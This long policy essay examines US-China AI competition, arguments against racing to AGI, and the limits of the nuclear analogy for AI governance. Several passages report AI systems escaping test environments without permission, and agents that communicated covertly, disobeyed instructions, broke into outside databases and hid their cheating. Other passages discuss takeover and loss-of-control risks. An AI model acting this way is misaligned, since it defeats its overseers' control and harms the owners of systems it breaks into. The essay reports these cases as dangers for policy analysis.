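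Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua's report that Xi called on the two countries to work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the commitment Bessent described would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major.

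An earlier understanding is better documented. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published the wording.

By Patell and Guest's standards, the Shenzhen understanding is cheap talk, since a government would lose very little by breaking a promise whose terms it has never spelled out. It also does not address the fear that might lead to a preventive war, because a human being can still order a disarming strike or the sabotage of a datacenter. Mazarr wants each government to promise not to attack the other's AI programme, but neither has announced such a promise.

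The United States has also made reassurance harder. After the September summit, Trump said that the country was leading by at least a year, would not be "putting on brakes" and did not want to "open it up" to China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official estimating what the United States would do with a decisive advantage would have to weigh these words and actions against the promise Bessent described.

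## The case against racing

Mazarr and his colleagues want to make AI competition safer. Other writers think the great powers should not race for AGI at all, even if one of them is authoritarian. The strongest version of this view appeals to self-interest, so a government can accept it without putting humanity before its own country.

The philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing in *Against racing to AGI*. They define AGI as AI that can pursue complex goals on its own for long periods and is at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive field. They count a state as racing if its main aim in AI policy is to get AGI before anyone else, so simply wanting a strong AI industry doesn't qualify. A racing state refuses to slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's.

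They grant their opponents that AGI is possible soon, that it would give whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that a rival is racing or probably will. They argue that racing would still be a mistake.

### What a race would make more likely

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five ways in which advanced AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

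- AI systems with aims of their own take power from people.
- The people who control AGI use it to dominate everyone else.
- A state starts a preventive war to stop a rival from getting AGI.
- A series of AI-driven shocks weakens institutions until they collapse.
- People hand one decision after another to AI, because those who refuse fall behind, until they can no longer take control back.

Supporters of racing usually put their hopes in alignment research, which tries to make AI do what its developers intend. But a complete solution would remove only the danger of AI with aims of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five dangers had an independent 5 per cent chance of happening. The chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent, and perfect alignment would lower it only to about 19 per cent. Alignment might even help a would-be dictator, because he would need AI that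 obeys him.

A government deciding whether to race needs to know how much danger racing would add, and nobody has measured that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on the general point that a state in a hurry gives up some safety for speed. They accept that most of the dangers would exist even if only the rival raced.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes nuclear dangers besides the possibility that AI could find submarines. Swarms of autonomous drones could do enormous damage without clearly crossing the line into nuclear war, and might destroy the command systems that the victim needs in order to retaliate. A weaker state that is losing ground might let computers decide when to launch. The Soviet Union's partly automatic "dead hand" system is a precedent. Governments also cannot count AI capability as they once counted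 missiles, so two states might each go to war expecting to win.

Supporters of racing reasonably reply that the best way to learn to control advanced AI may be to have some, both to study and to do part of the safety research. *Against racing to AGI* answers with a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays below the level of capability the developer knows how to handle. Tests can show that a system is about to cross that level, but the warning is useful only if the developer can then stop. Faster development also leaves less time to use each generation of AI for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, each model is replaced after half the time, so researchers get half as much safety work out of it.

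A racing state could make up for this by running twice as many copies of each model on safety, but it would have to take the chips away from the effort to get ahead. More chips also would not speed up some of the necessary work, such as deliberating in a legislature or persuading a rival government to sign a treaty.

### What the winner would get

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether winning would bring a decisive advantage. A state might need AI many generations ahead of its rival's, and the rival could try to prevent so large a gap by training on the leader's outputs, sabotaging its datacenters or stealing its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level should keep out the most capable states. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025)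 reports that the philosopher Toby Ord draws a similar lesson from the Manhattan Project. He expects the main ideas to leak even under security like that of Los Alamos, which would leave the leader very little time for safety work.

AI that rapidly improved itself might give one state a large lead before rivals could react. But its developers would be more likely to lose control of it, and then no state would have the advantage.

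Doubts that the winner would gain dominance weaken some of the earlier warnings, because a winner that cannot dominate others is less able to abuse its position. Still, both arguments count against racing, since the race is very dangerous if the winner would gain dominance and there is little reason to race if it would not. This reasoning leaves out a moderate advantage, which would hurt the loser without letting the winner dominate it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count competition for such an advantage as racing, although according to Mazarr a moderate advantage is closer to what both governments expect.

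### Whether threats of sabotage would be safer

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider MAIM as an alternative to racing. It would slow every country down, giving researchers and governments more time. They doubt it could last, because better algorithms and chips should eventually let developers do without the huge datacenters that rivals can attack.

They also see two new risks. The first is that conflict could escalate if a government wrongly concluded that a datacenter held a forbidden project and fired missiles at it. Deterrence requires everyone to understand the rules, and they recall a saying from the Cuban missile crisis that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". President Kennedy said something like this in October 1962, when an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. The second risk is that states expecting to fight over AI may train their systems to overpower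 an enemy, which may make those systems more inclined to seek power in general. States might train such systems anyway, so it is unclear how much deterrence would add to this risk.

A race increases the risk of nuclear war too, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether racing or deterrence is worse. They therefore leave open whether states should pursue deterrence. They are much more confident that states should seek cooperation, which could make better use of any time that deterrence gained.

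### Whether the reasons for racing defeat themselves

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that two assumptions held by people who want to race imply that racing is a mistake. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, great enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. The other is that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

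If both assumptions are true, a racing state faces three dangers. Rivals will see its project as a threat to their existence and may attack it. If they do not, the state may lose control of a system that is, by assumption, stronger than any army. If it keeps control, the few people in charge will have the same overwhelming power over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which could end the democracy they were racing to defend.

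Katzke and Futerman think a racing state could avoid a serious risk of attack in only three ways. The rival might not realise what is at stake, but then it would not be racing either. The project might stay secret, but it would need datacenters that satellites can see. Or the rival might believe it could still win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to spare any time for safety.

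This list omits a rival that understands the danger and expects to lose the race, but does not dare to attack a nuclear power. A rational state attacks only if it expects to succeed without suffering more harm than it can bear, and a rival that sees the danger and expects to lose the race may not expect this. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting such a war over an activity that looks harmless, though they think clear signs of an intelligence explosion might change this.

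The argument about losing control is right about how bad the result would be. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would require very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop controls. That would raise the probability of losing control, but not necessarily to a high level. They say they take no position on the probability, yet end by calling it high. The danger to democracy matters a great deal to citizens, but not to the state in their model, which seeks only to survive.

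Even if racing is very dangerous, holding back may be worse, as Katzke and Futerman's own example illustrates. In it, the United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control and endanger everyone. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence. Because it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it goes ahead.

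The two assumptions support a narrower conclusion, that racing is worse than mutual restraint for a state that wants only to survive. Such a state gains little from superintelligence if it is confident that nobody else will build it. Racing can still be rational if the state expects its rival to go ahead, and a state that wants dominance for its own sake may not want mutual restraint.

### "Better dead than Red" and three in a million

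The example also depends on treating Chinese dominance and extinction as equally bad. Suppose China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. The United States should then hold back if it considers extinction more than about two and a quarter times as bad as Chinese dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the willingness to take such risks with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that this attitude could lead officials to accept a 10 per cent or higher chance of losing control of AI, and they contrast it with the caution of the physicist Arthur Compton. By their account, after Germany's defeat, scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer asked Compton what risk was acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. A 10 per cent risk would be more than 30,000 times that limit.

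The figure is poorly documented. It comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage, in which Buck gives the limit in her own words and adds that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, replied in 1976 that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was impossible. He also thought Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, according to *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015).

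The number also varies between retellings. Horgan gives one in three million, while *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives three in 100,000. The paper calls the story apocryphal but still uses the name "Compton constant" for the probability of losing control of superintelligence.

The date also matters, because Compton is a better example for opponents of racing if the story took place in 1942 rather than 1945. Bethe told Horgan that Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton in 1942, when Hitler might still have got the bomb first. Compton told Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If Buck quoted him correctly, he was rejecting "Better dead than Red" while the race still seemed real.

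A 1946 report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller is firmer evidence of how the physicists reasoned. Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* explains that they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger and still found that burning air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. But they called further work "highly desirable" because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says the report stayed classified until 1973, so Buck's readers could not have checked her story against it.

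Compton's limit is therefore weak evidence of what the Manhattan Project considered acceptable. The contrast with AI holds even without that limit, because the physicists could calculate from well-understood forces that the disaster would not happen, and AI developers have no comparable calculation. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

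### The Baruch Plan

Some physicists tried to prevent a nuclear race before it began. In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to approach the Soviet Union about international control of the bomb, and they refused. In March 1946 the US government published a plan for such control by a group under Dean Acheson, the undersecretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. Oppenheimer supplied many of the plan's ideas.

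The group doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear programmes, since the same plants could supply both power stations and bombs. It wanted an international authority to control the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Any country that built its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no country could gain much by seizing the plants on its soil.

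Bernard Baruch kept most of this in the proposal he took to the United Nations that June, but he added "swift and sure" punishment for violators and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The authority would take control in stages.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, demanded that governments ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months, and only then work out controls. Soviet officials saw international ownership and inspection as interference in their economy. They expected the United States and its allies to have a majority in the authority, and the veto was their main protection against such majorities. The American plan would also have required the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium deposits while the United States still had its bombs. The UN's atomic commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten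 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor a few days before the vote.

Historians disagree about whether better terms would have helped. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans did. Critics of the United States reply that it offered terms it would never have accepted in Moscow's place, and tested two bombs at Bikini during the talks. Acheson thought Baruch's language about punishment would almost certainly prevent Soviet agreement. Others put more weight on the order of the steps, because each government had to make itself vulnerable before it knew that the other would do the same.

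According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, AI researchers tend to treat the plan's failure as a warning, though some have revived the idea of international control. The lesson depends on why the plan failed. If Stalin's ambition caused the failure, no design will work until both governments want an agreement. If the American nuclear monopoly caused it, governments should negotiate now, before anyone has superintelligence.

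### If only one side holds back

The best reply to opponents of racing is that restraint by one side hands the lead to the other. If the United States stopped and China did not, Americans would still face most of the dangers of AGI but have less influence over how it was built. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not fully answer this reply, since they take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

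They argue instead that no state can be certain of this, and that racing makes it more likely. In 2025 they saw little sign of a real race, because governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies published their models. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found no clear public evidence that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. They also cited American chip sales to China as a sign that the United States had not consistently raced, but this point has weakened since Washington tightened its chip rules in November. Companies can also race without a government telling them to.

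Advocates of leading the AI race want a head start so that they can use some of the extra time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan requires China to let the United States win and then accept American terms. It also requires an American government that would actually slow down to make AI safe, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

Opponents of racing also want restraint to be mutual. Katzke and Futerman propose a treaty that would ban only superintelligence projects and leave countries free to compete in other kinds of AI. They argue that the situation is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would keep the treaty as long as it was fairly confident that the other was keeping it. They also argue that inspection need not be perfect. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) likewise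 argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

A treaty of this kind must clearly distinguish superintelligence projects from ordinary AI. Katzke and Futerman expected the difference to be fairly visible, but the models that companies now sell to the public also help develop their successors. Enforcement is another weak point. *Against racing to AGI* suggests starting with severe economic sanctions but concedes that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of war might be enough to keep states from cheating, in which case their treaty would depend on much the same fear as MAIM.

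Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if every other form of cooperation failed. Such research would make whoever first used superintelligence more likely to know how to control it, even if that was a state that had broken its other promises.

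## The case against the nuclear analogy

People on both sides of the argument about racing appeal to the Manhattan Project and the Baruch Plan, but some critics think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI whichever side uses it. "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy", published in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026 and carried in Russian by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, is one of the fullest versions of this objection. It grants that advanced AI resembles nuclear technology in being powerful, hard to control, and useful for both good and harmful purposes. But it argues that people who draw the analogy overlook differences that make AI harder to govern, and credit nuclear governance with successes that are still disputed.

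The comparison is common among the people who build AI. Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Amodei, who recommends the history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his staff, has compared himself to Szilard. The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories design American nuclear weapons, also announced in a post that "AI is the next Manhattan Project" (quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*). In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks analysts have neglected three parts of the comparison: who has the authority to act, how nuclear safety compares with AI safety, and what the Manhattan Project label implies.

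### Private companies make the decisions

AI companies choose what to build, raise their own money and sell the result to the public. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, they also develop AI faster than governments can regulate it. Companies built much of the first atomic bomb too, but they worked for a single customer, the US government, which owned everything they made. DuPont built the Hanford reactors, which made plutonium for the bomb, and charged one dollar above its costs. Union Carbide ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge.

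A government may be unable to keep the promises it makes abroad about AI. The superpowers owned the missiles they agreed to limit in 1972, but an American president who promised China to slow down AI would need a way to make several private companies obey. The nuclear-policy researchers LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. They think the same is true of nuclear weapons.

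The US president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Gibbons compares this to the power of AI company heads to decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

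The usual justification for sole authority is that a president might have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles. No company has to release a model within minutes, so this reasoning does not justify sole authority at a company. A missile does its damage within half an hour of launch, while the harm from a model depends on what its users do with it over months or years. Gibbons quotes the *Foreign Affairs* article's remark that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to this kind of public release. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot take back weights it has published.

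### The same model does the useful and the dangerous work

Nuclear technology has fairly few uses, while AI is spreading into almost every industry. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, argue that this difference alone makes the nuclear analogy "conceptually flawed" as a basis for policy.

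The difference matters most for proposals modelled on the Nonproliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they may have peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear states promise to work towards disarmament. This bargain is possible because power stations and bombs usually need different material. Most reactors run on uranium containing 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while a bomb typically needs about 90 per cent. A country can therefore generate nuclear power without holding bomb material, although enrichment plants, which can produce both and which worried Acheson and Lilienthal's group, remain a weak point.

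AI has no close equivalent of low-enriched uranium, which can fuel a reactor but not a bomb. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software for engineers to fix can also find them for a thief, and training it to refuse does not reliably prevent this.

AI Frontiers recommends governing AI sector by sector, with different rules for hospitals, banks and armed forces. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, takes a similar view and compares AI to electricity and the internet. Sector rules suit most everyday uses of AI, but they do little to govern a model that is not yet in use. The models that broke out of their test environments in 2026, for example, belonged to no sector. The comparison to electricity can also mislead, because electricity spread slowly and cannot break into computers as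 AI models can.

### Inspectors can weigh plutonium

The Agency's inspectors check a nuclear plant much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each period they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Inspectors can detect stolen plutonium by accounting for it, but the same method would miss a stolen copy of an AI model. Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100, ships out 80 and ends with 512. Eight kilograms are missing, which the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as enough for one bomb. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so nothing would be missing. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the *Foreign Affairs* article, adds that whoever has the copy can also adapt it.

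An agency for AI could not rely on an inventory of models, because thieves can copy them. It would have to prevent the first theft or control something that thieves cannot copy. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposes controlling powerful chips through an agreement modelled on the Nonproliferation Treaty. Only states with good enough domestic regulation could have the chips, which inspectors could in principle count. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) favours norms for AI over attempts to lock down its development.

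Accounting for plutonium is less exact than the warehouse example suggests. A plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could lose 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, and the loss would be within the margin of error. The Agency therefore also uses cameras and seals.

### The technology keeps changing

The physics of a chain reaction sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, so the International Atomic Energy Agency can use the same threshold for decades. Thresholds for AI go out of date much faster. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer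 could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the compute, and the presumption would not cover the new model unless regulators had lowered the threshold.

New technology can undermine arms treaties, though this problem was milder for nuclear weapons than it is for AI. The 1972 SALT agreement limited missile launchers just as the superpowers were beginning to put several warheads on each missile, so the number of warheads kept rising. Negotiators had years to respond with new limits, whereas AI negotiators might have only months.

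### Nobody has seen the danger

The destruction of Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do. The *Foreign Affairs* article argues that AI has had no comparable event, so governments must ask the public to support controls on a danger that still seems abstract. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that their models left test environments and reached the internet without permission. The reports alarmed officials in Washington, but the incidents were remote from most people's lives and did no large-scale damage. According to the article, the incidents probably cannot sustain the political pressure that lasting oversight needs.

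This overstates how much Hiroshima did for arms control. Talks on the Baruch Plan failed within a year and a half of the bombing. As Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* notes, the International Atomic Energy Agency dates only from 1957 and the Nonproliferation Treaty from 1970. But within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, in which no nuclear weapon exploded, the superpowers had set up the hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. A near miss that frightens leaders may therefore be enough to bring about agreements, though they have to understand how close they came to disaster.

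Comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack may also direct attention to the wrong kind of harm. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a Stanford security centre, calls this comparison "misleadingly simple" and prefers one with nuclear winter. Scientists warned in 1983 that smoke from burning cities could darken the sky and ruin harvests in countries far from the war. Damage from AI might likewise build up gradually as it spreads from one system to another. A government that took this view would watch more closely for small failures that make one another worse. The essay also warns that thinking about AI in all-or-nothing terms would repeat one of the habits that made the nuclear arms race dangerous.

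### AI can act without orders

A bomb does nothing until someone uses or mishandles it. Modern War Institute points out that even the doomsday machine that people feared during the Cold War was a crude object with no will of its own. Nuclear security therefore meant controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI developers also have to control a system that might outwit them.

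Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* disputes part of this. It finds little evidence that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, acted of their own volition, but it accepts that they communicated covertly, disobeyed instructions, broke into outside databases and hid their cheating. Even if the agents had nothing like a will, they differed from bombs because they disobeyed instructions, and the owner of a damaged database would still have the same problem.

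A threat against Beijing cannot restrain an AI that has escaped Beijing's control, although the threat may make Beijing more careful beforehand. But rivals have a stronger shared interest in preventing this kind of accident than they had in most nuclear matters, because an AI that escapes control may harm its owner first, whereas a nuclear weapon that works properly mainly endangers the enemy.

Nuclear engineers could at least estimate the probability of an accident. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) notes that American nuclear researchers devised the first frameworks for analysing risk, and warns that using AI models in national security could start a race to the bottom in safety standards. In 1968 the Pentagon set a limit of one in a billion on the chance that a weapon in normal storage would explode by accident during its lifetime. Engineers approach such low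 probabilities by combining safeguards. If three switches each fail independently once in a thousand times, all three will fail together once in a billion times.

Layered safeguards are weak if a single accident can defeat several of them at once. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs on board. The break-up triggered several steps in the arming of one bomb, and a single switch prevented the explosion. The problem is worse with AI because nobody can divide a trained model into separate switches and measure how often each one fails. Copies of a model also share its flaws, so using one copy to check another adds less protection than a second switch would.

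Homeland Security News Wire argues that nuclear accidents happened even though governments were in charge, which suggests that regulation and international cooperation would do little for AI safety. Its example is the "demon core", a ball of plutonium that killed two Los Alamos physicists in separate experiments in 1945 and 1946. But after the second death, the laboratory stopped doing such experiments by hand and ran them by remote control. The accidents are better evidence that safety rules tend to come after the first deaths.

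### Whether nuclear governance succeeded

Those who want to copy the nuclear system usually point out that nuclear weapons spread less than President Kennedy feared. In 1963 he thought 15 to 25 countries might have them within about a decade. Today nine do, and almost every country belongs to the Nonproliferation Treaty.

The *Foreign Affairs* article gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty less credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan gave up early weapons programmes because the United States threatened to withdraw military support and offered protection and trade if they complied. The cost discouraged Sweden and Switzerland. Argentina and Brazil abandoned their programmes after they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb enough to withstand the pressure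 and built it. Even China and France, which the treaty recognises as nuclear states, joined only in 1992.

The Agency's record is also mixed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, but they missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The Agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared work. It did better at first in North Korea, where its measurements in 1992 suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it admitted. But the Agency could not force North Korea to comply, and the country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI agency could likewise miss a secret project, or find one that nobody was willing to stop.

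The treaty's effect is hard to measure because the countries most willing to sign it were often those that least wanted a bomb. Kennedy's forecast is also a poor baseline, since nobody knows whether it would have come true without the treaty. Still, if Israel already had nuclear weapons by 1970, as most historians believe, only three countries have acquired them since then and kept them. The treaty was worth having even if it was only partly responsible for that.

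The article's argument about the absence of nuclear war is stronger. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials planned an invasion without knowing how many nuclear weapons were on the island, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. Hotlines and arms talks did not prevent any of this, and most of them came later.

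If pressure from the superpowers did more than the Agency to stop the spread of the bomb, an AI agency without joint American and Chinese support would probably be weak. The critics' best evidence about what would fail therefore also comes from nuclear history, which the article itself calls a useful starting point.

### What an analogy has to share

Defenders of the analogy can accept every difference on the critics' list. The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in 1983 that a good analogy carries over relations between things, and that the things themselves may have little in common. Someone who compares an atom to the solar system means that light bodies circle a heavy one, and the comparison holds even though the nucleus isn't hot. The nuclear analogy is mainly about rivals who fear each other's progress, work in secret and may do harm that nobody can undo. Software is easier to copy than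 plutonium, but this doesn't make the rivals any less afraid.

Chakravorti (2026), writing in *Foreign Policy*, finds several similarities between AI and the early nuclear age, including brinkmanship, a need for coordination and inadequate institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 scholarly works, concludes that the analogy can still provide ways to think about rivalry, warnings from failed attempts at control, and a wider range of policies. The Modern War Institute thinks no other body of strategic thought is as rich on escalation and mutual vulnerability, but wants policymakers to use it with discernment.

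Policymakers often lack that discernment. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decisions to escalate in Vietnam in 1965. President Johnson's advisers relied heavily on comparisons with the Korean War, in which a communist north had also attacked a non-communist south. They gave much less weight to the French defeat in Vietnam eleven years earlier. The strong surface resemblance to Korea hid how much harder the war in Vietnam would be to win.

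### A test for borrowing from nuclear history

One way to guard against such mistakes is to ask what caused the nuclear outcome and whether the same cause is present with AI. Differences that do not affect that cause can be ignored.

Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, thinks one lesson AI negotiators should take from nuclear verification is that definitions are annoying but critical, and this lesson holds up. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed each superpower only one new type of intercontinental missile, so negotiators had to decide when a modified missile counted as new. They drew the line at a change of more than 5 per cent in its length, diameter, launch weight or the weight it could carry. They needed this rule because each side had a reason to pass off a forbidden missile as an improved version of an old one.

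AI companies would have the same reason to stretch a definition, and more opportunities to do so, because they update their models constantly. Amodei's proposed law would limit how quickly a new model may help to build the next, so it would have to define "new". The 5 per cent rule can't be applied to AI, since nobody knows which features of a model to measure, but the law would still need some rule to guard against cheating.

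The Manhattan Project does not justify a government crash programme for AI, although the US-China Commission cited it as a reason for one. The government had to fund the bomb because it had no other buyer, whereas private investors already fund AI. A successful explosion also showed that the bomb was finished, but no single test would show that a country had finished developing AI. Nor does the label favour one policy, since Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, called for a new Manhattan Project to dismantle nuclear arsenals, according to Common Dreams.

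A government might still have good reasons to take over AI development, such as better security against theft, but it would have to argue for them directly. Gibbons wants the US government to have time and space to deal with AI's dangers, and comparing AI development to a wartime race against Hitler makes both harder to ask for.

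## Would the first state gain lasting dominance?

States that want to lead in AI and states that want to sabotage a leader both assume that a lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning complete and lasting dominance. A state might achieve only part of this, such as being able to win any war for a few years but not to stop others from catching up. The closest historical test is the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949.

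### What the atomic monopoly obtained

The American arsenal was much smaller than most people supposed. In *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the historian David Alan Rosenberg puts the stockpile at two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. The military kept none assembled, and putting one together took 39 men more than two days. Only about 30 bombers, all based in New Mexico, could carry one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers assessed the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity, but did not expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender.

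The American atomic monopoly was of little use in diplomacy. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped it would make the Soviet Union more accommodating when the foreign ministers met in London in September 1945. His Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the meeting ended in deadlock. Over the next three years, communists loyal to Moscow took full control of Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, and in February 1948 they seized power in Czechoslovakia.

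That June the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. A B-29 had dropped the bomb on Hiroshima, but the planes he sent could not carry atomic bombs. The Western allies supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American nuclear monopoly had not prevented the blockade, but it may have helped deter Soviet forces from shooting down the transport planes. It may also have discouraged an attack on Western Europe, where the Soviet army was much stronger, but historians have found little sign that Stalin planned one.

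A shortage of warheads explains only part of this record. In 1956 the United States had several thousand warheads and the Soviet Union a few hundred, yet Washington did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising. Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article on AI and nuclear deterrence with Nikita Lalwani, told 80,000 Hours that during the monopoly American leaders had not wanted another war or the role of aggressor, and had doubted that the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack.

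Someone who expects AI to be decisive can reply that the bomb was a single weapon, slow to build and good only for destruction. AI might supply many kinds of power at once, and developers can copy it in minutes.

### How a small lead could grow

To show how this might happen, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does research as well as the best people and works 100 times as fast. On paper, that equals a million researchers. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre of RAND asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million first-rate programmers at the touch of a button.

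Progress would speed up by much less than these numbers, because experiments would still take time and chips, and thousands of copies would often pursue the same ideas. But even with a tenfold speed-up overall, a decade of AI development would take a year.

At that pace, a country with a six-month head start makes what would have been five years of progress at the old rate before its rival can begin. What happens next depends on whether the pace holds. The table assumes that the follower goes through the same stages six months later.

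| Leader's pace after the first six months | Gap when the follower begins | Six months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at ten times the old rate | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| Doubles every six months | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Halves every six months | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

The follower is always six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in capability can be large or small. It can catch up faster by stealing or copying the leader's models, and it will fall further behind if it has fewer chips. If the leader kept advancing at ten times the old rate and the follower at only five times, the gap would grow each year by five years of progress at the old rate.

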